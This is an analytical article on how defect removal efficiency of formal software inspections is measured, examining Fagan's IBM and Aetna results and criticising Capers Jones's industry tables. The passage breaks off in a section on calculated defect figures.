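# How Many Defects Formal Software Inspections Catch

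## What defect removal efficiency measures

A formal software inspection is a planned reading of a program, design or other document by a small group of trained colleagues looking for defects. A defect is anything in the work that would make it fail or depart from its specification. IBM engineers developed the method in the first half of the 1970s, and companies and researchers have been measuring it ever since. They mainly measure the share of defects present at the start of the reading that the group finds, which engineers usually call defect removal efficiency, or DRE. Most figures from industry are between 50 and 90 percent. Experiments in which the researchers know the defects beforehand often give lower figures.

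A team that finds 80 percent of the defects leaves the other 20 percent for testers or users to find. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* that AI coding assistants increase the amount of code people have to review, so the share of defects left behind matters more than it used to.

### How a formal inspection works

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the procedure, and later versions keep most of it. A trained moderator, preferably from another project, plans the inspection, making sure that the material is ready and that the inspectors have time to read it. The material's author may brief the group. Each inspector then studies the material alone, often with a checklist of errors found in earlier inspections. At the meeting, a reader paraphrases the material piece by piece,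 and the others interrupt when they see a defect. Someone records each defect with its type and severity, and the group moves on without trying to fix it. Afterwards the author corrects the defects (rework) and the moderator checks the corrections (follow-up).

Fagan's team had four members: the moderator, the program's designer, its coder and a tester. NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) requires at least three people to share the roles of author, moderator, reader and recorder. NASA bars the author from serving as moderator or reader, because authors tend to read what they meant to write. Both Fagan and NASA keep meetings to about two hours, since teams find fewer defects after that. Fagan estimated that one complete inspection of systems software by four people takes 90 to 100 person-hours.

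Many reviews don't follow this formal process. In a walkthrough, the author leads colleagues through the work, and the group learns about it, discusses alternatives and looks for errors in the same meeting. Fagan (2002), in *A History of Software Inspections*, reserved inspection for work its makers say is complete, and wrote that adding even one more purpose to the meeting significantly reduces its ability to detect defects. Most code today is reviewed less formally. A programmer posts a proposed change, called a pull request, and colleagues comment on it online when they have time. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites research by Bacchelli and Bird in which style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent dominated the comments. A rate measured on formal inspections is therefore weak evidence about everyday code review.

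Testers run the program and watch for failures. They then have to locate the fault behind each one, as Wagner notes in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (2006). An inspector sees the defect itself, and can do so in a design before any program exists. According to Process Impact, a software consultancy, inspections also tend to reveal different kinds of errors than testing does. That is a good reason to do both, but it makes measurement harder, because the defects an inspection missed are usually counted from test results. Defects of a kind that neither inspectors nor tests are good at catching may never be counted.

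### The formula and its missing term

For a single inspection the definition is:

DRE = found / (found + escaped)

"Found" is the number of defects the inspection recorded. "Escaped" is the number present at the time that the inspectors missed. Fagan used the same ratio in 1976 and called it "error detection efficiency". Jones (1996), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, dated its use in top companies to the 1960s.

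On the day of the inspection, the moderator can count the defects found but not the ones that everyone missed. The usual substitute for the missing count is the number of defects that people find later. *Defect Removal Metrics*, a set of course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, points out that the total keeps growing as more defects turn up, so a late calculation is more meaningful but less useful to the project.

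Suppose an inspection finds 60 defects. Testers then find 30 more, users report 5 in the first 90 days after release, and another 15 turn up over the following years. All 50 later defects were already in the code when the inspectors read it.

| Date of the calculation | Escaped defects known by then | DRE |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 30 | 60/90 = 67% |
| 90 days after release | 35 | 60/95 = 63% |
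| End of the product's life | 50 | 60/110 = 55% |

The inspection is the same in every row, but its measured efficiency drops by twelve percentage points only because it was calculated later. Even 55 percent is too high if the program contains latent defects, which are escaped defects that nobody has discovered yet. If there were 20 of them, the true efficiency would be 60/130, or 46 percent, but nobody could report that figure until those defects were found.

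Latent defects appear to be common. Wagner cites an analysis by Adams in which the probabilities that individual faults cause a failure follow a geometric progression, so some faults cause failures often and many others almost never do. Martyn (2021), recalling the same work from memory in a mailing-list message, described data from IBM mainframes in which many latent defects appeared only once in tens of thousands of hours of use. A defect that rare may matter little to a user, but it counts as much in a DRE calculation as one that crashes the program every morning.

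### Three ways to get a denominator

For most industrial figures, the organisation keeps its inspection records and counts the defects that testers and users find afterwards, up to an agreed date. Some counts stop very early, such as the "depth of inspection" defined in *Four-Step Approach Model of Inspection (FAMI) for Effective Defect Management* (2012), which divides the number of defects found by inspection by the number found by inspection and testing together. The 67 percent in the example is a depth of inspection. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, counts defects until 90 days after release, and notes that an industry benchmarking group gets higher figures solely because it stops at 30 days.

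The number of escaped defects counted in any fixed period after release depends on how fast users adopt the software. In an anecdote posted as a reader's comment on the testing site DevelopSense, a client's managers tracked escaped defects for six months after each release. The client's customers were very large companies that typically took about a year to start pilot use and eighteen months to two years to deploy fully. Most of the bug reports arrived only then, because hardly anyone was using the product during the six months of tracking.

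Waiting can also make an inspection look worse than it was. Programmers go on changing the code after the inspectors have read it, and some of their repairs are bad fixes, which introduce new defects. If 10 of the 30 defects that testers found in the example had entered the program after the inspection, the figure at release should be 60/80, or 75 percent, instead of 67 percent. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes how to correct for this by tracing each later defect to its source and counting only those that the inspection should have caught, which takes work and a fair amount of judgement.

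DRE also depends on which defects are counted. Fagan's definition of an error covered malfunctions and deviations from specification. NASA's inspectors classify defects as major, minor or clerical, with clerical defects being errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar. Suppose 20 of the 60 defects found by inspection in the example were clerical, while testers and users reported only malfunctions. Without the clerical defects, the lifetime DRE drops from 55 percent to 40/90, or 44 percent. The RIT slides recommend leaving minor and cosmetic defects out of most such metrics, because a team can improve its numbers just by nitpicking. Published figures do not always include enough detail to tell whether a team did this.

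A second approach is to give readers a document with known defects, which researchers have either already found or planted on purpose (seeded defects), and count how many the readers report. Researchers can calculate the result, usually called a detection rate, the same day, without waiting for users to report defects. The rate can be misleading, though, because planted defects may be easier or harder to see than the ones programmers make by accident, and the document may contain real defects that the researchers missed.

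The remaining approach, called capture–recapture, estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between the lists of inspectors who work independently. The larger the share of defects that appear on only one list, the more defects probably remain unfound. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate, the same number as on Fagan's whole team.

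An organisation with a record of past rates can also run the formula backwards:

escaped = found × (1 − DRE) / DRE

In Fagan's example, an inspection finds 10 defects in a module when inspections usually catch 50 percent, which implies that about 10 remain. This estimate depends heavily on the rate, since 2 or 3 defects would remain at 80 percent and about 23 at 30 percent. It also assumes that this inspection went about as well as earlier ones, but a short list of defects could equally be the result of good code or a tired team.

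### One reader, one team, several inspections

A defect removal percentage means little unless the reader knows whether it describes one inspector or the whole team. If three inspectors find four, four and three of a document's ten defects, their individual rates are 40, 40 and 30 percent. If they find seven different defects between them, the team's rate is 70 percent, well above any individual rate.

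Researchers disagree about how much the meeting adds to the pooled lists. Fagan saw preparation mainly as a way to understand the material and expected inspectors to find most errors in the meeting. Kamalı and colleagues recount later work that suggests otherwise. Votta found that inspectors identified most defects while preparing alone, and Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in detection between inspections with and without a meeting. If this holds generally, a team's rate depends largely on the defects its members find individually, counting duplicates once.

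Several inspections together have a cumulative rate, which is higher again. Fagan reported that in one systems-programming project the design inspection and the code inspection together found about two thirds of all errors reported during development, and remarked that each one separately must have found less. The 82 percent that Fagan reported for an insurance company's program is likewise a joint figure for two inspections. For stages with rates p₁ and p₂, where the second rate refers to whatever the first stage left behind, the arithmetic is:

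cumulative rate = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two stages that each remove 50 percent of the defects reaching them remove 75 percent in total. The second stage's rate, p₂, applies only to the defects the first stage missed. Those are likely to be harder to find, so a team that finds half the defects in fresh code cannot count on finding half of the remainder.

Tests belong in the same chain, so the DRE of a whole project is easily mistaken for that of its inspections. In an invented project in the RIT slides, the requirements review removes 5 of the 15 requirements defects, the design phase removes 16 of the 48 defects present by then, and the coding phase removes 61 of 130. No stage, tests included, removes more than about 55 percent of the defects it could have found, yet the project as a whole removes 148 of its 166 defects before release, or 89 percent. In the earlier example, inspection and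 testing together had removed 90 of the 95 defects known after 90 days. A company could truthfully report a DRE of 95 percent for that product, although inspection alone had found 63 percent.

### Efficiency, effectiveness and defects per hour

The terminology is inconsistent. RIT lists "defect removal efficiency", "defect removal effectiveness", "error detection efficiency" and "fault containment" as terms for the same idea. Other authors distinguish effectiveness from efficiency. Wagner defines effectiveness as the share of defects found, and efficiency as the number of defects found per unit of effort, such as a staff-hour. Briand and colleagues also call the share "effectiveness", and they exclude the "efficiency" measures of Fagan and Jones from their comparison of efficiency models because these measures ignore cost.

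So a sentence about the "efficiency" of inspections may describe either quantity, and the units are often the only clue. In the studies that Wagner collected, effectiveness ran from 8.5 to 92.7 percent and efficiency from 0.16 to 6 defects per staff-hour. (Wagner counts every kind of document reading aimed at finding defects as inspection, formal or not, which probably accounts for some of the spread.)

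The share of defects found and the number found per hour can move in opposite directions. Suppose the inspectors in the earlier example spent 100 staff-hours finding 60 of the 110 defects that were eventually discovered. If they spend another 100 hours on the same code and find 15 more, their share rises from 55 to 68 percent, but their overall yield falls from 0.6 defects an hour to less than 0.4.

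## Fagan's first measurements at IBM and Aetna

### One COBOL program

The insurance company behind the 82 percent figure was Aetna Life and Casualty, of Hartford, Connecticut. According to Fagan, two programmers in its data processing department wrote the program in June 1975. It was a COBOL application with eight modules and 4,439 statements, not counting comments. Between three and five people took part in the inspections. They read the design before anyone coded it and the code before anyone tested it, and Fagan states that Aetna changed nothing else about its development process. The count of defects ran until the program had been in use for six months:

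| Activity | Defects found per thousand statements | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Design and code inspections | 38 | 82% |
| Unit test and preparation for acceptance test | 8 | 18% |
| Acceptance test | 0 | 0% |
| First six months of use | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 46 | 100% |

The zeros are the most striking part of the table, but their significance depends on how heavily Aetna used the program, which Fagan doesn't report. The table also counts serious and trivial defects together, although a footnote classes 51 percent of those found by inspection as logic errors, mostly logic the programmers had left out.

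Fagan pooled the results of the two inspections, so there is no separate rate for each. If every defect had been present from the design onwards and both inspections were equally effective, each would have needed to catch only 58 percent of the defects that reached it for the two to catch 82 percent overall. But only the second inspection could catch mistakes made in coding. If half the defects arose in coding, each inspection would have needed to catch about 72 percent.

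The inspection meetings covered 652 statements an hour for the design and 539 for the code, four to six times the pace of IBM's systems programmers, so the two inspections needed about 15 hours of meetings. Aetna finished the program in 46.5 programmer-days, including the meetings, while its automated estimating program had predicted 62. Fagan counts the difference as a saving of 25 percent, but a single forecast can easily be wrong by that much. Evidence on cost has stayed weaker than evidence on detection, and *A Review of Software Inspections* describes universal agreement that inspections are effective but uncertainty about their economics.

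### 204 defects or 46

The table gives defects per thousand statements. The program had 4,439 statements, so 46 per thousand comes to about 204 defects, of which the inspections found about 168. When Briand and colleagues collected published inspection rates in 1997, they reported the per-thousand figures as totals, writing that Aetna had detected 46 defects and that inspections had found 38 of them.

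The column heading shows which reading is right, and the percentages are a small extra check. Fagan printed 82 percent, which matches 168 out of 204 (82.4 percent), whereas 38 out of 46 is 82.6 percent and would normally round to 83.

The misreading leaves the rate almost unchanged but makes it look much less certain. Suppose that inspectors had the same chance of catching each defect, independently of the others. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the count, then depends on the number of defects:

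| Reading of the table | Found / total | 95% interval (Wilson method) | DRE if 20 latent defects remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 defects in all | 38/46 | 69% to 91% | 58% |
| 46 defects per thousand statements | about 168/204 | 77% to 87% | 75% |

Read correctly, the Aetna figure is therefore a fairly precise measurement of what happened at Aetna, provided that few latent defects remained. It is still weak evidence about any other program, because defects are not independent. A programmer who misunderstands a file's layout may make the same mistake in five modules, and an inspector who knows the layout will catch all five. Two people made all 204 defects and a handful of colleagues looked for them, so for estimating what inspections catch in general, the sample is one program.

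Fagan's own paper shows how much projects can differ. In the systems-programming project, design and code inspections found about two thirds of the reported defects. That share is below both intervals in the table, and counting any defects that users found later would lower it further.

### The comparison with walkthroughs

The 1976 paper describes a larger study inside IBM, on part of an operating system. Three programmers designed the component and 13 coded it. Teams inspected the design, the code and finally the unit testing. Fagan estimated that, per thousand lines, the design inspection saved 94 programmer-hours and the code inspection saved 51, while the unit test inspection took 20 hours more than it saved. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for managers of data processing departments, adds that IBM dropped the third inspection for this reason.

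Overall, coding productivity rose by 23 percent. People who know that researchers are watching them may work harder (the Hawthorne effect), so Fagan took another sample at random after inspections had become routine. The gain in that sample was 22 percent, which makes the Hawthorne effect an unlikely explanation.

The quality result comes from comparing the inspected component with a similar one whose developers had used walkthroughs. In equivalent testing between the end of unit test and system test, the inspected component had 38 percent fewer defects per thousand lines. This figure isn't a DRE, because it compares the defects left in two different pieces of software.

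Converting one into the other requires the DRE of the walkthroughs, which Fagan does not give. Let w be that rate and p the rate for inspections. If both components started with the same density of defects, and unit testing removed the same share of whatever reached it, then:

p = 1 − 0.62 × (1 − w)

| DRE of the walkthroughs (assumed) | Implied DRE of the inspections |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38% |
| 30% | 57% |
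| 50% | 69% |
| 70% | 81% |

So the same result could have come from mediocre inspections that replaced useless walkthroughs or excellent inspections that replaced good walkthroughs. It also comes from comparing only two components. If the programmers who wrote the inspected component made fewer mistakes, the table overstates the effect of the inspections.

Fagan warns that the operating-system results depend on many factors and "cannot be considered representative of every situation", and he offers them only as an illustration of what IBM had achieved in samples. He gives no such warning about the Aetna figures, though they come from a much smaller project. He does qualify the inspection speeds measured there, writing that inspections of application programs would be much cheaper "if these rates are generally applicable".

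### The 93 percent at IBM Respond

Fagan reported several more company results in a 1986 follow-up article. The highest detection rate that Briand and colleagues report from it is 93 percent of all defects over the life cycle, for a 6,271-line PL/I program at IBM Respond in the United Kingdom.

IBM had already published raw counts for what is very probably the same project. In August 1978 it added to its manual a report on a spare-parts tracking system that IBM's Information Services Ltd. had developed in England. That system also had 6,271 lines of PL/I, and Fagan's 1986 article cites the newsletter that contained the report. However, IBM describes a team of five, whereas Briand and colleagues mention seven programmers.

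IBM lists the defects by stage and, for the inspections, by severity:

| Stage | Major | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial design inspections | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Detailed design inspections | 40 | 150 | 190 |
| Code inspections | 94 | 147 | 241 |
| Unit test | – | – | 41 |
| System test | – | – | 11 |
| Pilot installation and first six months of operation | – | – | 0 |

The inspections found 449 defects, 136 of them major, and the tests found 52. From these counts one can calculate at least three different rates:

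| What counts | Calculation | DRE |
|---|---|---|
| All inspection defects, all test defects | 449/501 | 90% |
| Major inspection defects, all test defects | 136/188 | 72% |
| Major inspection defects, system test defects only | 136/147 | 93% |

The last row matches the published 93 percent. That doesn't prove Fagan calculated it this way, but the other obvious combinations give different results. If he did, 93 percent is too high for the inspections alone, because the programmers ran their unit tests after the code inspections. The inspectors had missed the 41 defects found in those tests as well as the 11 found in system test.

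The 90 percent rate is inflated because it counts minor defects, many of which no test could reveal, such as a missing comment between two blocks of declarations. The 72 percent rate is the fairest of the three. IBM treated the counts in much the same way when it estimated the savings from inspections, comparing the 136 major defects with those found in testing and ignoring the minor ones. For that estimate, IBM also assumed that users would eventually report six defects, in line with its target of one per thousand lines in the first year. Adding those six to the total lowers the rate from 72 to 70 percent.

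Finding the defects took the team and its moderator about 540 hours of preparation and meetings, or four hours for each major defect. The code inspections took a little over three hours per major defect, while the few initial design inspections took almost 22. The team had started using inspections partway through the project and skipped some of the initial design inspections, so a full set might have given a somewhat different rate.

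IBM compared this project, too, with one that used walkthroughs, a 10,000-statement system called "Project X". After unit test, testers and pilot users found 8.7 defects per thousand lines in Project X and 1.76 in the parts system. IBM concluded that inspections could cut the frequency of such defects to a fifth with no extra manpower.

The counts suggest that the projects differed in more than their reviews. Project X's 8.7 defects per thousand lines would be about 54 defects in a program the size of the parts system. Unit testing of the parts system missed 11 of the 52 defects that reached it. If unit testing of Project X missed the same proportion, about 260 defects must have reached it in a program that size. That is more than the 188 major and test defects found in the parts system's entire history, so even walkthroughs that caught nothing could not explain the difference. Project X's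 programmers probably made more mistakes or tested their units less thoroughly. The 38 percent in the operating-system study could partly reflect a similar difference, but Fagan's paper doesn't include the counts needed to check.

The 1986 article also covers two companies that inspected without trained moderators. Briand and colleagues give a detection rate of over 50 percent for both the Standard Bank of South Africa, with 143,000 lines, and American Express, with 13,000 lines of system code. Training may well help, but the gap between these figures and the 82 and 93 percent can't show by how much, because the four projects differ in many other ways. These two programs were two to thirty times the size of the others, and one consisted of system code, which IBM's inspectors read much more slowly than applications. "Over 50 percent" is also only a lower limit.

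### Which projects people report

All these figures come from organisations that had reason to be pleased with inspections. Fagan took the Aetna data from an IBM marketing newsletter of March 1976. People in close contact with the parts project wrote the report on it, and IBM published that report in a manual meant to help customers decide whether to adopt the method. The counts could still be right, but somebody chose these projects, and a marketing newsletter was unlikely to feature a company whose inspections found only 30 percent of its defects.

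Some of the selection happened before anyone had results. IBM advised managers to try inspections first on a project that was going well and had no unusual time pressure. This was sensible for a fair trial, but many real projects are late, and their inspectors have less time to prepare. The managers of the parts project had also agreed to stop the inspections at any sign of serious harm to the team's morale, which would have left no complete set of counts to publish.

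To see how large the effect could be, suppose 20 companies have rates that are normally distributed, with an average of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If only the two companies with the highest rates publish, their average will be about 80 percent, and readers will overestimate the typical rate by 20 points even though both companies measured honestly. Nobody knows how many companies tried inspections in the 1970s and didn't publish their results, so Fagan's figures can't be corrected for this effect. Although they are good evidence that inspections can reach such rates, they are poor evidence of the typical rate.

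Fagan later acknowledged that many organisations had seen modest or poor results, and blamed incomplete or incorrect use of the process. His explanation is plausible, since a team that skips preparation will presumably find fewer defects. But it becomes circular if a low detection rate is taken as evidence that a team misused the process, because then no result could count against the process. To avoid that, someone would have to judge how well a team followed the process before knowing how many defects it found.

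By then Fagan ran a company that taught an extended version of the method, the "Fagan Defect-Free Process". The Chicago Software Process Improvement Network lists results reported by its users, including a 10- to 20-fold reduction in the defects that customers report, or 90 to 95 percent fewer. Like the 38 percent, this figure compares the defects left over with and without the method, so it is not a DRE. The process also includes measures to keep programmers from repeating mistakes, so part of any such reduction would come from preventing defects rather than finding them.

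## Capers Jones's industry tables and their critics

Fagan's rates come from a few projects that IBM or its customers chose to describe. Capers Jones, an American consultant on software measurement, published averages of 87 percent for design inspections and 85 percent for code inspections, which he attributed to thousands of projects. In *The Economics of Software Quality*, a review of a book that Jones co-wrote, Floyd (2013) names him as one of two authors often cited in the literature on software measurement.

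### From IBM to 13,000 projects

Jones worked for IBM in the 1970s, then helped run the first software measurement programme at ITT, a large conglomerate. In 1984 he founded Software Productivity Research (SPR), which assessed its clients' projects and sold software for estimating new ones.

Jones says that in the 1970s IBM began counting bad fixes and defects in requirements, designs, code and user manuals, and that it developed the function point in the same period. The function point measures software size by what a program does for its users, which lets engineers compare defects in documents with defects in code. SPR's clients supplied most of the later data. In 2001, Jones wrote in CrossTalk, a journal of defence software engineering, that the full data set covered more than 10,000 projects from over 600 companies and about 25 government agencies. By 2011 he put the number of projects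 at more than 13,000.

Most of Jones's clients were Fortune 500 corporations. A company that pays consultants to measure its software probably takes more care than most, but Jones also drew on lawsuits, which presumably involved worse software than usual.

Jones calculates defect removal efficiency (DRE) from the defects found before release and those that customers report in the first 90 days. This gives one combined rate for all the reviews and tests. Calculating a rate for design inspections alone requires tracing each later defect to its source, and Jones doesn't explain in his 2011 paper how his clients did this. He does warn that bad fixes, invalid reports and defects inherited from earlier releases complicate even the calculation of the combined rate.

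Jones calls the total number of defects a project can expect its "defect potential". His approximate US averages for 2011 were:

| Origin of defect | Defects per function point | Delivered per function point | Removed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1.00 | 0.23 | 77% |
| Design | 1.25 | 0.19 | 85% |
| Code | 1.75 | 0.09 | 95% |
| User documents | 0.60 | 0.12 | 80% |
| Bad fixes | 0.40 | 0.12 | 70% |
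| Total | 5.00 | 0.75 | 85% |

Code accounts for only 35 percent of the defects counted in Jones's national average of 85 percent, so that average can't be compared directly with a rate for defects in code.

### The 2011 removal rates

The same paper lists removal rates for 24 kinds of review and test. These are the ones most relevant to inspections:

| Activity | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
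| Formal design inspection | 65% | 87% | 97% |
| Formal code inspection | 60% | 85% | 96% |
| Formal requirements inspection | 50% | 78% | 90% |
| Informal peer review | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Desk checking (programmers reading their own work) | 25% | 45% | 55% |
| Unit test (manual) | 15% | 38% | 50% |
| Function test | 33% | 40% | 55% |
| Regression test | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| System test | 27% | 42% | 55% |
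| Acceptance test | 15% | 35% | 40% |

By these figures, even the worst code inspection does as well as the best informal peer review. Jones describes the ranges as measured, but he doesn't say how many projects each row is based on.

Jones appears to have estimated at least some of these rates. He prints all 72 to two decimal places, yet every one is a whole number and 60 are multiples of five. For regression testing, he gives an average equal to the minimum and a maximum ten points higher, but any project above the minimum would have raised the average above it. The minimums are also surprisingly high. The minimum for code inspections is 60 percent, but among thousands of projects some tired or unprepared inspectors must have found less, so "minimum" probably means the low end of the usual range.

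Jones's descriptions of the same activities also vary. In his 2012 article *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, he wrote that inspections consistently catch more than 85 percent of defects, but that was roughly their average in his 2011 paper. He also wrote that most forms of testing catch less than 35 percent, although none of the 17 test averages in the 2011 paper is below 35 percent.

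Jones's averages also look high compared with Fagan's results. Jones's average for a single inspection is higher than the 82 percent that two inspections together caught at Aetna.

Steve McConnell's *Code Complete*, a widely used programming handbook, gives much lower rates than Jones does. *Defect detection*, a set of notes that copies the handbook's table, shows 45 to 65 percent for formal design inspections, with 55 percent the most common rate. The top of that range is the lowest rate Jones gives. For formal code inspections, the most common rate is 60 percent. According to Burke's *The best ways to find bugs in your code*, Jones wrote two of the papers McConnell cites, so McConnell's figures are not a fully independent check. The difference in rates is large in practice. If a design contains 100 defects, an inspection at 55 percent leaves 45 of them and one at 87 percent leaves 13.

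### The 70 percent of 1996

Jones had earlier made a more modest claim. IfSQ's *Inspection catches 70% of defects* summarises a column he wrote in 1996: design and code inspections together usually remove at least 70 percent of the defects in a product. (The summary's title leaves out both "together" and "at least".)

Whether this agrees with the 2011 figures depends on which defects are counted. If design inspections catch 87 percent of design defects, code inspections catch 85 percent of coding defects, and neither catches anything else, together they remove 2.58 of the 3.00 design and coding defects per function point, or 86 percent. But they remove only 52 percent of all 5.00 defects, because nobody has inspected the requirements or the manuals. The real share would be somewhat higher, since people inspecting a design will notice some mistakes in the requirements.

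The 70 percent figure may not be a rate for inspections. *Impact of combining code/design reviews*, an unsigned spreadsheet, copies a table it credits to Jones. The table shows the share of defects that projects find when they use none, some or all of four formal methods: design inspection, code inspection, quality assurance and testing.

| Formal methods in use | Worst | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
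| None | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| The most effective one | 45% | 60% | 68% |
| The most effective pair | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| All four | 95% | 99% | 99.99% |

These must be rates for whole projects, because even projects with no formal method find 40 percent of their defects. If the most effective pair is design and code inspection, the "at least 70 percent" figure from 1996 may be the worst case in the third row. It would then include defects found by informal reviews and tests.

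The rows of Jones's table are also hard to reconcile. The median share of defects remaining is 60 percent with no formal method and 40 percent with the most effective method alone, so that method removes a third of the defects that would have remained. The other three methods, used alone, leave medians of 55, 47 and 43 percent. If each method removed the same share of the remaining defects in combination as it does alone, all four together would leave about 21 percent, but Jones's median for the combination is 1 percent.

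Jones calls such combinations synergistic, and he may be partly right, since a clean design is easier to test. But synergy alone seems unlikely to explain a twenty-fold difference. Companies that use all four methods probably also have better programmers and more time, and comparing companies doesn't separate the effects of those advantages from the effects of the methods.

### Two model projects

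To show what inspections are worth, Jones's 2011 paper works through two invented projects of 1,000 function points each. They are illustrations, not measurements.

The first project relies on four kinds of test. It starts with 5,000 defects, and 7 percent of repairs introduce a new one. The second project holds design and code inspections before the same four tests. Jones also assumes that it uses the Team Software Process, a disciplined development method, which lowers the starting defects to 4,500. With both the method and the inspections, 3.5 percent of repairs introduce a new defect, and every test is more effective.

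Jones's calculations mishandle the new defects that repairs create. In the first project, unit testing finds 1,900 of the 5,000 defects and the repairs create 133 new ones, so 3,233 should remain. Jones prints 2,967 because he subtracted the new defects instead of adding them. He adds them correctly after the inspections in the second project, but after every test in both projects he either subtracts them or leaves them out.

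| Stage | Tests only: rate | Left, as printed | Left, corrected | Inspections first: rate | Left, as printed | Left, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | – | – | – | 85% | 809 | 809 |
| Unit test | 38% | 2,967 | 3,233 | 42% | 457 | 481 |
| Function test | 40% | 1,780 | 2,030 | 45% | 251 | 272 |
| Regression test | 35% | 1,114 | 1,369 | 40% | 147 | 167 |
| System test | 42% | 613 | 835 | 47% | 76 | 91 |

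There is a second slip in the final percentages. Jones defines DRE as the defects removed divided by those removed plus those delivered. The rates he prints instead match one minus delivered divided by removed:

| Calculation | Tests only | Inspections first |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 85.32% | 98.33% |
| Jones's definition, with his counts | 87.2% | 98.4% |
| Jones's definition, with bad fixes added | 84.3% | 98.0% |

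The two mistakes partly cancel out, and neither changes the general picture. The assumptions have more influence.

Inspections account for most of the improvement. If the first project added inspections that caught 85 percent of defects and changed nothing else, it would deliver 175 defects instead of 835. The further drop to 91 comes from fewer initial defects, fewer bad fixes and better tests, which Jones credits to the Team Software Process and inspections together.

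The 85 percent is generous, because Jones applies it to every defect in the project, including those in requirements and user manuals, although the team inspects only the design and the code. With the 52 percent calculated above, the second project would deliver about 256 defects and have a DRE of 94.5 percent, just below the 95 percent that Jones considers a minimum professional requirement.

The model also counts every delivered defect, whereas the 90-day rule counts only those that customers report within 90 days. If customers of the first project reported half of its 835 remaining defects in that time, Jones's rule would give it a DRE of 91.5 percent instead of 84.3 percent. So if the US average of 85 percent comes from the 90-day rule, the average product contains more defects than his table of origins shows.

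### How often repairs go wrong

The 7 percent in the first model is Jones's US average for bad fixes. In the 2012 article, Jones put the rate at a fraction of 1 percent for an excellent engineer repairing simple code, and at more than 25 percent for a novice working on a complex module that already has many defects. He had been an expert witness in a lawsuit over a financial package whose vendor needed five attempts and nine months to repair one bug. The first four each failed and added new bugs. By the time the fifth worked, the customer had restated its accounts for the previous year.

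Bad fixes make an inspection less useful than its detection rate suggests. If inspectors find 85 percent of the defects and 7 percent of the repairs introduce a new one, the number of defects falls by 79 percent. With a bad-fix rate of 25 percent, it falls by only 64 percent. Formal inspections include a follow-up step partly for this reason, but Jones doesn't give separate bad-fix rates for checked repairs.

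Jones's average potential of 5.00 defects per function point already includes 0.40 for bad fixes. A model that starts from 5.00 and then adds bad fixes equal to 7 percent of all repairs therefore counts some bad fixes twice.

### A table that stayed the same for 13 years

The best-known criticism of Jones's data came from Michael Bolton, a software tester, in two blog posts in 2014. In DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)*, Bolton compared slides of "U.S. averages for software quality" from talks that Jones gave in 2000, 2002, 2005, 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2013. Every number in the table was the same each time, though most of the talks were titled as surveys of the state of the art in that year.

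The other post, also on DevelopSense, compared Jones's project totals with his statements about new data. Until 2008 he said that about 75 projects arrived each month, and from 2010 he said 50 to 75.

| Talk | Total projects | Added since previous talk | Expected at the stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 12,000 | – | – |
| May 2005 | 12,500 | 500 | 2,550 |
| January 2008 | 12,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
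| November 2010 | 13,500 | 1,000 | 1,650 to 2,475 |
| May 2012 | 13,500 | 0 | 900 to 1,350 |
| August 2013 | 13,500 | 0 | 750 to 1,125 |

Bolton was too lenient on the 2010 talk. He counted 21 months since the previous talk instead of 33, and so concluded that the increase of 1,000 almost fitted the lower rate.

There could be innocent explanations. One of Bolton's readers suggested that Jones might have been dropping old or abandoned projects from the total. Jones retired from SPR in 2000, and may have kept repeating a line about new data that was true when he ran the company.

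The slow growth could partly explain why the table didn't change. If the figures are averages over everything since 1984, the 1,500 projects added between 2002 and 2013 make up only a ninth of the total. If those projects averaged 1.5 design defects per function point, the overall average of 1.25 would move by only 0.03, which rounding could hide. But this explanation requires the monthly figures to be wrong, because 50 or more new projects a month would have made up over a third of the data in 2013. Averages that change this slowly also couldn't show whether inspections or software had improved. I think the simpler explanation is that Jones made the slide once and kept using it.

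### What counts as a potential defect

Bolton also asked what a "defect potential" is. In the 1997 edition of *Applied Software Measurement*, Jones defined it as the sum of all defects found during development and in use. In the 2008 edition he changed it to the "probable" number of defects, which is a forecast rather than a count, and Bolton couldn't find out what the forecast was based on. He also wondered whether a mistake counts as a defect if, for example, a programmer mistypes a variable's name and corrects it three seconds later.

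These questions affect DRE because the defect potential is its denominator. If the 5.00 defects per function point include only defects that people found, they omit latent defects, and the true removal rate is below 85 percent. If the 5.00 is a forecast, the accuracy of the 85 percent depends on the formula used to make it.

Jones admitted part of the problem in the 1997 edition, which DevelopSense quotes. He wrote that "this kind of data is clearly biased", because very few companies tracked defects precisely enough over a product's life. The 2008 edition names IBM, Motorola and AT&T as examples of the few that did and ranks them among the best companies for quality, so averages from such companies are not US averages.

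According to the 1997 edition, its data came from projects that used formal design and code inspections and a full series of tests. Elsewhere Jones says that inspections, static analysis (automatic checking of code without running it) and testing together remove 95 to 99 percent of defects, and he treats 85 percent as normal for projects that only test. If his data came mainly from projects with inspections, it's hard to see how he measured the 85 percent.

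### Exactly 20 defects per thousand lines

At least one of Capers Jones's defect tables contains calculated numbers. The Shape of Code blog post "Applied Software Measurement", by Derek Jones (no relation), examines figures from Capers Jones's book of the same name. They cover ten versions of a telephone switching system, each in a different programming language. Capers Jones modelled two of the versions, which never existed. He also gave all ten a size of 1,500 function points, although the book's text puts the original sizes between about 1,300 and 1,750.

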